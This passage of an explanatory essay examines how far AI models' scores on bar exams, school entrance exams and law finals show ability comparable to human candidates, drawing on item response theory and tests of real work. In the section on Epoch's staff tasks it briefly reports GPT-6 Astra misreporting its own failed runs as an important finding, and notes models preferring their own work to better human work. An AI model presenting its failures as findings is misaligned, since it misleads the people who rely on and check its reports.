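| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates (estimated) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed (estimated) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row, yet its standing falls from the top tenth to slightly below the middle. Its written percentile falls furthest, to the 15th, which is the least reliable figure in the table. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone with a written score below 135, half the usual pass mark for the whole exam. But a candidate with 130 for writing and 145 for multiple choice has 275 points and passes in most of these states. Martínez concedes that the cut is unrealistic and expects the errors in the two halves to balance. They probably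 don't, because including such candidates would raise GPT-4's written percentile, though likely by only a few points.

The choice of comparison group matters less near the top of the scale. A score of 350 is above the 99th percentile in February and July, at the 96th among first-timers, and at the 94th among those who passed. A model that gets nearly everything right, as o1-preview did on the Dutch mathematics exam, will rank high in almost any group of candidates.

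### How the essays got their marks

All of these percentiles depend on the 298-point score being correct. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, compared with 75.7% in the original study, so the dispute is about the score on the written half.

Two of the original researchers, a law professor and a licensed attorney, marked GPT-4's written answers by comparing them with real candidates' "good" answers published by state bars. They agreed on an average of 4.2 out of 6. They also sent blinded samples to peers, who rated them as high or higher.

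Martínez objects that real bar examiners follow detailed guidelines for each question, train for the task and begin by marking 30 sample essays blind to check that they agree with one another. Katz and colleagues, by contrast, reported no rubric and no experience of bar marking, and knew at first which answers were GPT-4's. They used answers published by Maryland, which does not disclose the marks those answers earned. Martínez also finds the written score suspicious because GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on three other writing exams in OpenAI's tests.

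The conversion to points adds another uncertainty. The 140 points are 4.2 ÷ 6 × 200, but examiners in a real sitting scale written marks to the group's multiple-choice scores, so the points a 4.2 would earn depend on how well the other candidates wrote. The formula is roughly plausible, since it converts a mark of 4, which most states treat as a pass, to 133 points, close to half of the usual pass mark.

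Small marking errors have large effects on the percentile. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez calculates that if GPT-4's written score were nine points too high, correcting it would lower its written percentile from the 48th to the 31st among July candidates, and from the 42nd to the 24th among first-timers. Nine points are only about a quarter of a mark on the six-point scale, and law professors often disagree by more than that. Martínez adds that GPT-4 would then be below the 5th percentile of lawyers, but this follows from the method, because the group of lawyers excludes scores below 135 and GPT-4's corrected score would be 131.

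Katz and colleagues acknowledged in the published version that they could not replicate the official process. They wrote that they had debated each score and tried to be somewhat conservative, and that an error large enough to change their conclusions was unlikely. Katz told Molander that the multiple-choice score left a lot of room for error in the rest. That is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4 passed, because with 157 points from multiple choice it needed only 113 from writing to reach 270, an average mark of about 3.4. Martínez accepts that the marking would have to be wildly wrong for GPT-4 to fail.

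For its article *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Live Science asked OpenAI for a response. A spokesperson pointed to a line in the report that names the outside collaborators who ran the exam, but that line does not explain the 90th percentile. Martínez did not have the essays marked again, so the criticism shows that the written score is uncertain and gives some reason to think it was too high, but nobody has measured by how much.

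### Twelve hours for people, six minutes for GPT-4

OpenAI stated that it had simulated "the conditions and scoring of the real exam". Katz and colleagues' account of the marking contradicts the claim about scoring, and the conditions differed too. Human candidates have an average of 1 minute and 48 seconds for each multiple-choice question, 30 minutes for each essay and 90 minutes for each drafting task. GPT-4 finished the exam in six minutes, according to the New York State Bar Association. It faced no time pressure and did not get tired. Katz noticed that its essays had almost no typos, while even high-scoring candidates make mistakes under time pressure.

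The researchers also gave GPT-4 the parts of each essay question one at a time, reworded as complete sentences, because this produced more detailed answers. In the drafting tasks they moved the instructions to the end and again asked for one part at a time. A human candidate gets the whole question at once and has to plan the answer and divide up the time.

A model's percentile also depends on how the prompt is written, which a single figure doesn't show. On the multiple-choice half, Martínez compared a bare request to answer the question with a tailored prompt containing sample questions and explained answers. GPT-4 got 70.9% right with the first and 79.5% with the second, which moved it from the 48th to the 82nd percentile of those who passed. Human candidates prepare too, often with expensive courses, so a well-prompted model may be the fairer match for a well-prepared candidate.

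Candidates sit the bar exam from memory, but Martínez argues that GPT-4 effectively takes it "open-book", because its training compressed a huge body of text into the model. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, since it cannot look anything up and may recall things wrongly, as ChatGPT did when it invented Hong Kong cases. Still, a model trains on more text than any student can read, so recalling rules from seven subjects is much easier for it than for a person.

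Finally, how hard people try depends on what they gain from a higher score. Bar exam candidates gain almost nothing by scoring above the pass mark, so those who passed with 280 points may have been able to reach 300. At the New York State Bar Association's event, Martínez compared the exam to a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile. A recruit who runs it in seven minutes may be able to run much faster but has better uses for the training time. Higher LSAT scores help applicants get into better law schools, so an LSAT percentile is a better measure of what people can do.

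### Other classes and other readers

Minnesota's law students are an unusually strong group. Nearly all of them pass the bar exam on the first attempt, while about one candidate in five fails nationwide. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 163 on the LSAT, around the 88th percentile of test takers. That score is five points below the median for students who entered Minnesota in 2022.

ChatGPT's scripts would probably have ranked higher at a less selective school, but perhaps only slightly. Its bar exam results offer a rough check, because bar candidates come from law schools of every kind. Its 213 points put it at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates by Martínez's estimate, and its multiple-choice score put it at about the 6th. At Minnesota, its average multiple-choice percentile was the 7th. The groups are not equivalent, since bar candidates have revised for months, but these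 results don't suggest that ChatGPT would have reached the middle of an average class.

ChatGPT's grades depended on the grading curve as well as on the class. Under the Texas rule for large first-year classes, the bottom six exams in a class of 40 would get a B- or lower, so its B in Constitutional Law would have been a B- at best.

Dutch VWO pupils are selected for academic ability, but they take the English exams in a second language. A model that matches their average would beat the average Dutch teenager but could be mediocre among native readers. ChatGPT scored between the 46th and 76th percentile on the May 2022 paper, depending on re-prompting. It is not clear from other exams whether selection or language has the larger effect. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 87th percentile on the reading and writing part of the SAT, which American secondary-school students take for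 college admission, but only between the 8th and 22nd on the AP English Literature exam, which follows an optional college-level course. The tasks differ as well as the candidates, so these percentiles cannot be put on one scale.

The second-language problem barely applies to mathematics. Mathematics B pupils are a selected group within the VWO, so the models' percentiles among them are almost certainly lower than they would be among Dutch teenagers in general.

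### Which comparisons the scores support

People can easily lose track of the comparison group when they repeat a result. Guinness World Records' *Highest AI score in the US Bar Exam* puts GPT-4 ahead of 90% of "the humans that have taken the test", although the comparison covered only one sitting. Live Science corrected the 90th percentile but gave the 48th and 15th percentiles as those of first-time candidates, although Martínez had calculated them for people who passed. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a paper on training smaller models for the bar exam, does name the comparison group for each percentile it takes from Martínez.

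An exam study can support the claim that a chatbot did better than a particular cohort on a particular exam. For example, after some re-prompting, ChatGPT did better than most pupils who sat the May 2022 VWO English exam. That comparison is enough for a teacher worried about cheating.

Exam scores alone can't show that GPT-4 is better than lawyers. Even the strictest comparison group in Martínez's table is people who had just qualified, not lawyers at work, and their exam scores are estimates. An experienced lawyer who retook the bar exam without revising might well score below a new graduate and still be far more useful to a client. The scores also can't show that GPT-4 is better than adults in general. It would outscore nearly all adults on a bar exam because most have never studied law, but most law students would too, and that doesn't make them better than adults in general.

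## Do chatbots and students find the same questions hard?

Equal total scores mean that a chatbot and a pupil have roughly equal ability only if the order of difficulty of the questions is similar for both. A teacher who sees that a pupil scored 66 out of 76 on a mathematics paper can guess that the pupil lost most of the missing points on the hardest questions and would have little trouble with an easier paper. The same guess would have been wrong for GPT-4o, which also scored 66 on the 2023 Dutch paper but got only half marks on two questions of ordinary difficulty.

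### Item difficulty and the chance of a right answer

Item difficulty is how hard one exam question is, measured by the average share of its points that candidates earn. On the 2023 mathematics paper, pupils earned 88% of the points for question 5 and 16% for question 16. These shares depend on who sat the exam, because a question looks easier when stronger candidates take it.

Item response theory separates the candidate from the question. It gives each candidate an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, on the same scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer is

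P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ))

A candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance rises to 73% if the ability is one unit higher and to 88% if it is two units higher. Fuller versions of this model add a number for how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones, and another for the chance of guessing correctly.

If the Rasch model fits, two candidates with the same total get the same estimate of ability, whichever questions they answered correctly. But the model assumes that a question's difficulty, b, is the same for everyone. A question about cricket scores could break this assumption by being harder for pupils who have never seen the game than for equally able pupils who play it. *Analyzing the Equity of the Brazilian National High School Exam* (Guardieiro, Raimundo and Poco, 2022) examined the assumption for different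 groups of Brazilian students. The assumption is riskier for a chatbot, which learned in a very different way from any student.

### The 2023 mathematics paper, question by question

GPT-4o lost its ten points on questions 3, 4, 12, 14 and 16. According to de Winter and colleagues' results for each question, pupils earned 44% of the points on those five and 58% on the other 14. So GPT-4o tended to lose points where pupils struggled, but the evidence is weak. Without question 16, the pupils' 44% rises to 54%, close to their 58% on the other 14. Five questions picked at random would have been at least as hard for pupils as GPT-4o's five about one time in seven. Across all 19 questions, the correlation between GPT-4o's share of the points and the pupils' share is only about 0.37.

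The Rasch formula can roughly estimate how a pupil with GPT-4o's total score would have done on each question. If the average pupil has ability 0, the share of points that pupils earned on a question determines its difficulty. This is 1.68 for question 16 and −0.24 for question 3. A pupil with an ability of 2.0 would then score about 66 points. The table compares these estimates with GPT-4o's scores on the five questions where it lost points and on four that pupils found hard.

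| Question | Points available | Average pupil | Pupil with 66 points (estimate) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2.24 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.75 | 4.0 | 3 |
| 12 | 5 | 3.56 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 14 | 4 | 2.13 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 16 | 6 | 0.94 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.48 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 11 | 3 | 1.20 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 15 | 5 | 2.05 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 18 | 3 | 1.23 | 2.5 | 3 |

GPT-4o's result on question 16, the hardest on the paper, is close to the estimate for a pupil with the same total. Its results on questions 3 and 14 are odd, because pupils earned more than half the points on both and GPT-4o did slightly worse than the average pupil. The estimate is crude because it applies a formula for right and wrong answers to questions with partial credit, and it treats all pupils as equally able. A proper fit would probably spread the difficulties further apart, which would make the results on questions 3 and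 14 look even stranger. But strong pupils also have lapses, and these results come from a single sitting. GPT-4o lost four more points overall in its second sitting.

The choice of questions could therefore have changed GPT-4o's rank a great deal. On an exam made up of questions like 3 and 14, it would have looked like an average pupil, with 4 points out of 8 against the pupils' average of 4.37. On one made up of questions like 6, 11, 15 and 18, it would have had full marks, while pupils averaged 40%. A pupil's rank also shifts from exam to exam, but usually by much less. Teachers who hope to keep chatbots out by setting questions their own pupils find harder may therefore not make the exam any harder for a chatbot.

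o1-preview got everything right the first time, so its repeated attempts are a better guide to which questions it found hard. It failed question 3 almost as often as question 16 (6 and 8 times out of 20). For pupils the two questions were far apart, since they earned 56% of the points on question 3 and 16% on question 16.

The number of tokens o1-preview used is another indication, and it is available for all 19 questions. The rank correlation between tokens used and difficulty for pupils, measured by their share of the points, is about 0.60. The model therefore tended to use more tokens on questions that pupils found hard, but the match is far from exact. Question 14 took the second most tokens but was the ninth hardest for pupils, and question 12 took the sixth most although pupils earned 71% of its points.

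Some of these differences may come from the missing figures, because on some questions the models faced a different task from the pupils.

### The English paper

The English results show a clearer overlap. Cito had published pupils' results for each question on the May 2022 paper, and de Winter compared them with GPT-4's 50 attempts. The table splits the 43 questions into those that GPT-4 got wrong at least once and those that it got right every time.

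| GPT-4 version | Missed or inconsistent | Pupils' average score on these | Always right | Pupils' average score on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 7 questions | 63.0% | 36 questions | 75.8% |
| June 2023 | 9 questions | 67.7% | 34 questions | 75.3% |

The March gap of 12.8 percentage points is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The June gap of 7.6 points is less than twice its standard error, so it is less certain. Even in March, the gap was only about as large as the usual spread between questions, so GPT-4 must have missed some questions that many pupils got right and got others right that many pupils missed.

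De Winter suggests that exam boards could use such results to predict how hard a new paper will be. The other two papers have no published results for each question, but the official corrections for difficulty make the June paper the easiest (0.2), followed by May (0.4) and July (0.5). The March version of GPT-4 answered 84% of the May questions correctly every time, 78% of the June questions and 73% of the July questions. Both measures make July the hardest, but GPT-4's results make May the easiest instead of June. Three papers are too few to show whether the method works, and de Winter says that it needs further validation.

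### Yearly results in Poland

The results from a larger set of Polish exams are even less consistent. Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues (2025), in *LLMzSzŁ*, collected almost 19,000 closed questions from Polish school and vocational exams and tested dozens of models that anyone can download. For four of the best models for their size, they then compared each model's yearly scores with the candidates' results in the same years. The correlations are as follows.

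| Exam | Mistral Large | Llama 3.1 70B | Bielik 11B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior high school | 0.93 | −0.13 | −0.44 | −0.70 |
| Eighth grade | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.85 | −0.48 |
| High school | −0.29 | −0.31 | −0.58 | −0.47 |
| Agriculture and forestry | 0.05 | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.73 |
| Mechanics, mining and metallurgy | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.74 |

Eleven of the 20 correlations are negative, meaning the model tended to do better in years when people did worse. Jassem and colleagues suggest that the high correlations, if more data confirm them, would support using language models to check exams before publication.

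There is little reason to rely on the high values yet. The 0.93 for Mistral Large in mathematics comes from only five yearly averages and depends on two of them, 2018 and 2019. The other three years alone give −0.76.

These correlations also compare different measures. The models answered only closed questions, while the pupils' published scores include open ones, and the vocational figures for people are pass rates. In high school biology, the pupils' average fell from 43% in 2015 to 26% in 2023, while the four models' average rose from 48% to 77%. Jassem and colleagues suggest that the open questions may have become harder. If so, the models' scores would not reflect that change. The yearly averages also can't show whether people and models found the same questions hard.

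The Polish data show more about which questions were hard for the models. Mistral Large did worst on questions with numbers in the answers and on calculations, much as ChatGPT had on the Minnesota tax exam. Jassem and colleagues also looked for questions where a model gave the official answer a very low probability. One of these, from a 2018 exam on vehicle maintenance, had an error in its answer key. Models may be more useful for finding such errors than for predicting how hard people will find a question.

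### Putting models on the Brazilian scale

Brazil's ENEM, the national exam that many universities use for admission, allows a closer comparison because the government publishes students' answers to every question. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) used the 2022 exam to compare students with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MariTalk, a model trained on Portuguese text. For each question, it compared how students' answers were spread across the five options with the probability that each model gave to each option.

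All three models did well in the humanities and languages and worse in natural sciences and mathematics, roughly as students do. But GPT-4 answered only 23% of the mathematics questions correctly, where guessing would give 20%. The researchers allowed it only one token per answer, so it could not write out any working.

GPT-3.5 resembled the students most, even in subjects where the other models did better. It gave its top option a probability of 75% on average, compared with 90% for GPT-4. Students rarely all choose the same option, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option differs from them even when that option is correct. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, found the same overconfidence in larger models on tests of reading, American history and economics. Adjusting the temperature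 made the models' answers more like people's.

Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, scored ten models on the official ENEM scale. They estimated each model's ability using the difficulty, sharpness and guessing values that the exam authority had calculated from students' answers in 2022 and 2023. An ability of 1 is one standard deviation above 0.

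| Model | Questions right | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.4% | 2.74 |
| o4-mini | 84.4% | 1.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.4% | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 1.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.1% | 1.70 |

o4-mini got almost ten percentage points more of the questions right than GPT-4o, but the formula gives them nearly the same ability. DeepSeek-R1 got slightly more right than GPT-4o and comes out well below it. A likely reason is that ENEM's formula allows for guessing. When a candidate misses easy questions and gets hard ones right, the formula treats some of the hard ones as lucky guesses and gives less credit for them. That makes sense for a student, but a model may really be able to solve a question that students find hard while failing one that they find easy. The formula would then mark it down for not being human.

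Taschetto and Fileto conclude that similar accuracy can hide differences of more than one standard deviation between subjects. In mathematics, they put GPT-4o's ability at −0.42 and DeepSeek-R1's at 1.69, although the two had almost the same overall accuracy. Mathematics was the hardest subject for people and for the models in general, and the human sciences were easier for both. But the difficulty of individual questions within a subject could still differ greatly between people and models. Taschetto and Fileto leave checking whether the scale fits the models to future work, so their ability scores depend on the assumption that a question is equally difficult for a student and a model.

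*Class of LLMs* tested 22 models on the 90 questions of Brazil's 2025 exam for medical graduates. It used the exam's official item response method to compare the models with the thresholds for people, and the leading commercial models did best.

### Does the model of human difficulty fit?

In *GAOKAO-Eval*, Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested how models' scores varied with question difficulty on the 2024 Gaokao, China's university entrance exam. They chose open models released before the exam to ensure that the questions weren't in their training data, and 54 experienced examiners marked the written answers without knowing that a machine had produced them. The models' scores barely fell as the questions got harder, and they varied widely between questions of similar difficulty.

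The Rasch model fitted these scores very badly. Its R², a measure of how well a curve explains the data, was about −0.2. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and a negative value means that predicting the average score for every question would have been more accurate. Lei and colleagues conclude that a chatbot with a high score on such an exam may not have the abilities a person with that score would have.

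Lei and colleagues' difficulty values are a weak point because they came from a mixture of expert ratings and comparisons that involved language models, not from candidates' results. The values agreed closely with the experts' judgments, but experts can misjudge what candidates find hard, and this may explain some of the poor fit. When Lei and colleagues instead measured difficulty by the number of reasoning tokens o1 used on each question, the R² rose to 0.10, which is still poor.

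Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a later study, *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, which used measured human difficulty. They gave over 20 models, up to GPT-5, questions from American medical licensing exams, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT. They treated the models as a class of students and fitted a Rasch model to their right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each question was for them. These estimates matched human difficulty poorly, and questions that people found hard were often trivial for the models.

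The models' estimates of how hard people would find each question matched the human results poorly, and the models' own difficulty with the questions matched them even less well. The rank correlation between the estimates and the human results averaged 0.28 over all models, ranging from 0.13 in medicine to 0.41 in SAT mathematics. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 reached 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 reached 0.44. The models agreed more with one another than with people, so averaging the estimates of many models would not remove the error. Telling the models to act as weak, average or strong students and averaging the estimates over these roles raised the overall correlation only from 0.28 to 0.35.

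### When a model gets everything right

Li and colleagues' results suggest that the mismatch persisted as models improved, at least up to GPT-5. It becomes harder to measure on school exams, because a model that rarely makes mistakes leaves few errors to compare. For example, o3 answered every ENEM human sciences question correctly, so its answers can't show which questions were hardest for it.

A perfect score is also a problem for item response theory. In the Rasch formula, a higher ability always makes a full set of right answers more likely, so the best estimate of the candidate's ability is infinite. ENEM's method avoids this by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve, which pulls extreme estimates back towards the average. In the human sciences, o3's estimated ability is 2.79. That figure depends partly on the assumed curve and on how hard the hardest questions were for students,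 and o3's true ability could be much higher. Only an exam with questions that o3 gets wrong could show how much higher, and whether people find those questions hard too.

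## Does a good exam grade show general ability?

In 2025 o3 earned an A+ in property law at Maryland. That is good evidence that it would do well on another property exam, but weak evidence that it could handle a house purchase for a client. Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational testing, proposed that whoever interprets a score should set out every step between the candidate's answers and the conclusion, then look for evidence for each step.

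Kane calls the step from answers to marks scoring, and it holds if the marks reflect how good the answers were. Generalisation holds if the candidate would get about the same grade on other papers of the same kind. Extrapolation holds if the skill extends to tasks outside exams. Different claims need different steps:

| Claim about a chatbot | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| It could pass this course | The marks are right, and it would do as well on other papers in the course |
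| It reasons well about law | The marks are right, it would do as well in other courses and on other types of question, and recall or polished prose does not explain the grades |
| It could do a lawyer's work | It reasons well about law, and the skill carries over to research, clients and long tasks |

Strong evidence for one step in the argument from exam grade to general ability can't make up for a gap in another. Even if a torts exam is marked perfectly, the grade can't show how well a chatbot would do client work if exam skill doesn't carry over to that work.

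Generalisation is the easiest step to quantify. If the courses in each study were a random sample of law courses, ChatGPT's four Minnesota grades would be consistent with a long-run average anywhere from about a D to a B+ (2.25 ± 1.09 grade points), and o3's eight Maryland grades with one from a B+ to a little above an A (3.79 ± 0.45). The professors tested their own courses, so the samples were not random, and the true uncertainty is probably larger. Still, there was very little evidence that ChatGPT could earn a law degree, while it is fairly safe to say that o3 could do so as far as written exams are concerned.

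### The case for exams

A model's exam grade can be compared with people's grades, but most tests of language models have no human scores for comparison. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 such tests from leading conferences, and only 32.4% of the papers compared the models with people. Scores on the rest can show that one model beats another, but not how well either does by human standards.

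Exams also vary. The eight Maryland finals came from eight courses with different rules and styles of question, so a model can't do well on all of them with one trick.

Developers would also find it hard to tailor a model to a property final that one professor writes each spring, though they can still train it on exam-style questions in general. Bean and colleagues warn that once many researchers try to improve on the same test, they end up choosing methods that suit that test.

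Models' law exam grades rose from a C+ average to A+ in some courses while models also improved on other measures. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks, and found that AI had mostly improved broadly and continuously, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. If progress is that broad, a model with much better exam grades than its predecessor is probably better at many kinds of written work too. However, the study covers only tasks that a language model can attempt in text, which are closer to exams than most jobs are.

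Agreement between exams and other measures is weaker evidence of general ability than it looks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), tests of one ability should agree with one another and differ from tests of other abilities. Almost every measure of AI has risen since 2022, so law grades would track scores on chess puzzles or translation nearly as well as they track legal skill. Comparing models of the same age is a better check, and it reveals real differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, but its 164 in software engineering was below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A grade in one subject is therefore a poor guide to how a model ranks in another.

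### The case against

A professor who writes a problem question puts all the relevant facts on the page, and students know that the facts raise legal issues worth marks. Lawyers have to find the facts first, often in files that contradict one another. They also have to look up the current law, talk to clients, work on a matter through weeks of drafts and check their own work, and a written final tests little of this.

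A simpler problem is that examiners design questions so that people can finish them in time. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle awkward ones. Similarly, a good grade on a law exam with two pages of tidy facts doesn't predict how a model will handle a messier case.

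Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) shows how a good exam answer can fall short in practice. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, built 50 simulated tax cases containing 1,789 files in total. In one case, a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. American homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The AI agent correctly answered that both dates qualify.

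But the agent did not mention that the exclusion would run out once Anna had been away for three of the previous five years, around the end of August 2027. Selling after that could cost the client a lot of money. An examiner who had asked only about the two dates would probably have given the agent full marks.

Exams do test part of this skill, as ChatGPT's poor issue spotting in the Minnesota exams showed. The tax cases test it without the cue of an exam setting. Neither involves a live conversation, in which a client may not mention the most important fact until someone asks the right question.

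### A patent exam and a changed law

Two studies tested models on legal questions that resemble exam questions but are closer to practice. They mainly show how far a good result on one set of legal questions holds on another.

*Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (Khera, Alamian and colleagues, 2025) tested models available in 2024 on the preliminary paper of the exam for European patent attorneys, who represent inventors before the European Patent Office. Most candidates have already practised in their own country. Each question has four statements, which candidates mark true or false. The study used the papers from 2012 to 2024, except for 2020, when the exam was cancelled.

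The best model, o1-preview, judged 82% of the statements on legal rules correctly. Khera and colleagues put the professional standard at 90%, so no model would have passed. On an exam with ten legal questions and 40 statements, 82% means about seven errors, while the standard allows four. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B scored 50% and 55% in two set-ups, about what guessing would give.

o1-preview's full marks on the Dutch mathematics exam clearly did not generalise to patent law. The old papers are public, so memorised answers could have raised the 82% but not lowered it. The comparison also left out the second half of the paper, in which candidates analyse patent claims with diagrams, because some models could not process it. That half is closer to a patent attorney's daily work.

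In the study, patent professionals who read the models' explanations cared more about clarity and legal reasoning than about whether the final true-or-false answer was right, so their judgements did not match the automatic scores. A model could therefore look better or worse depending on whether the marker counted correct answers or assessed the explanations.

These are old results, and a model that earns A-range grades on today's law finals might well reach 90%. Newer models can still be uneven within a single subject, though. In early 2026, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 problems in Indian contract law. The problems were based on real cases, with names, dates and places removed to make the cases harder to recognise. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got all 20 problems on forming a contract right. On ten problems about forcing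 a party to carry out a contract, ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five.

Until 2018, Indian judges could choose whether to grant that remedy. Parliament then changed the law so that they must normally grant it. John and colleagues suggest that older judgments outweighed the new rule because there were many more of them in the training data. Missing information does not easily explain these errors, because the amendment, unlike the ruling that o3 missed at Maryland, was years old, and Perplexity could search the web.

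The ten problems on the changed law are a small sample. If ChatGPT's three errors had been equally likely to fall on any of the 30 problems, all three would have fallen among those ten about 3% of the time. Some answers in the key may also be open to dispute, because India's Supreme Court held in 2022 that the amendment did not apply to older contracts, then recalled that judgment in 2024.

The chatbots also had to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT gave wrong answers a rating of 9 or 10 on four of the 60 problems, Perplexity on nine and Meta AI on 19. John and colleagues concede that their prompt, which told the chatbots to act as a Supreme Court judge and give a definite verdict, may have encouraged high ratings. An exam marker usually takes off the same marks for a confident error as for a hesitant one, but the confident error is worse for a client because nothing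 warns them to check it.

### Tests made from real work

Some researchers skip exams and give models work that people are paid to do. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and marked the results against the standard it applies to employees. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 of these tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

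Hong and colleagues treat 65% as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work. Exam grading is more lenient. ChatGPT got a B at Minnesota after clearly spotting only one of five issues in one essay, and a Dutch pupil can pass with little more than half the points. Examiners give credit for the correct parts of an answer, but an employer also has to pay someone to find and fix the errors.

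The errors were often failures of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. This is what we would expect if exams overstate ability at work, because exam questions are nearly always clearly defined.

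Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two have about the same score on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. That last fault is the clearest evidence here of a skill that exams leave out, because nobody asks exam candidates to judge whether a colleague's answer is better than their own.

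Epoch's results slightly understate what models can do, because Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart most of the time. If a test drops tasks once models master them, its results can't show that mastery. The tasks are also few, come from one organisation and are unrelated to law.

Other tests include legal work. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to build tests and training material for AI, has models complete multi-hour tasks in corporate law, investment banking and consulting, using ordinary office software. The best score on these tasks is 75.5%, by Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Mercor, *APEX Benchmarks*). GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers law and ten other fields. The best model scored 12% when the test launched in November (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). By the end of the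 month, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which covers 206 tasks from 14 partner organisations.

| Test | Work it covers | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey's legal tasks | Legal work only | 91.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Epoch's staff tasks, November 2026 | Research, writing, graphics | 82% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
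| Mercor's professional tasks | Corporate law, banking, consulting | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| GDPx at launch | Law and ten other fields | 12% |

The scores range from 12% to 91.7%, mostly because the tests use different tasks and scoring rules, since the models they cover were released within months of one another. Kan and colleagues designed their test to be at the limit of what models can do, so a score of 12% is little evidence of how much ordinary legal work a model could handle. Mercor and Surge AI sell the kind of expert material that developers would buy to fix the failures. The three scores from mixed fields include no separate figure for law.

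Tests of real work, as much as exams, need an argument that their scores support the conclusions drawn from them. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study by Meimandi and colleagues, who found that tests of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims based on them.

Despite these flaws, the results consistently show that models with near-perfect or A-range exam grades still make mistakes in longer work, including ones a competent employee would have caught. This is evidence against the claim that a chatbot could do a lawyer's work unsupervised, but not against the claim that it reasons well about law, because a model can reason well about the facts it is given and still fail to look for missing ones.

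### When people use the models

Most lawyers who use a chatbot will use it as an assistant, so it also matters whether a good exam grade predicts how much the model helps a person. Choi and Schwarcz tested this by having 48 students answer law exams with GPT-4's help. It clearly raised scores on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. Students at the bottom of the class gained a great deal, while students at the top did worse with GPT-4 than without it.

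Part of this pattern could be regression to the mean. Students who had a bad day on the exam that ranked them would tend to do better next time with or without a chatbot, and students who had a lucky day would tend to do worse. But that cannot explain why GPT-4 with the best prompts beat the average student who had its help. A student who could always pick the better of the chatbot's answer and their own would do at least as well as either alone. Many students evidently couldn't, and a strong student who replaces a good argument with the chatbot's weaker one loses marks.

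In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Amy Monahan and Schwarcz then moved from exams to realistic legal tasks. They randomly assigned 60 law students to work with or without GPT-4 and marked the results blind. GPT-4 improved quality only slightly and inconsistently, but it made students much faster. Where quality improved, the weakest students again gained most. Slow and fast workers saved about the same amount of time, so an exam grade would have been a poor guide to the main benefit, which was speed.

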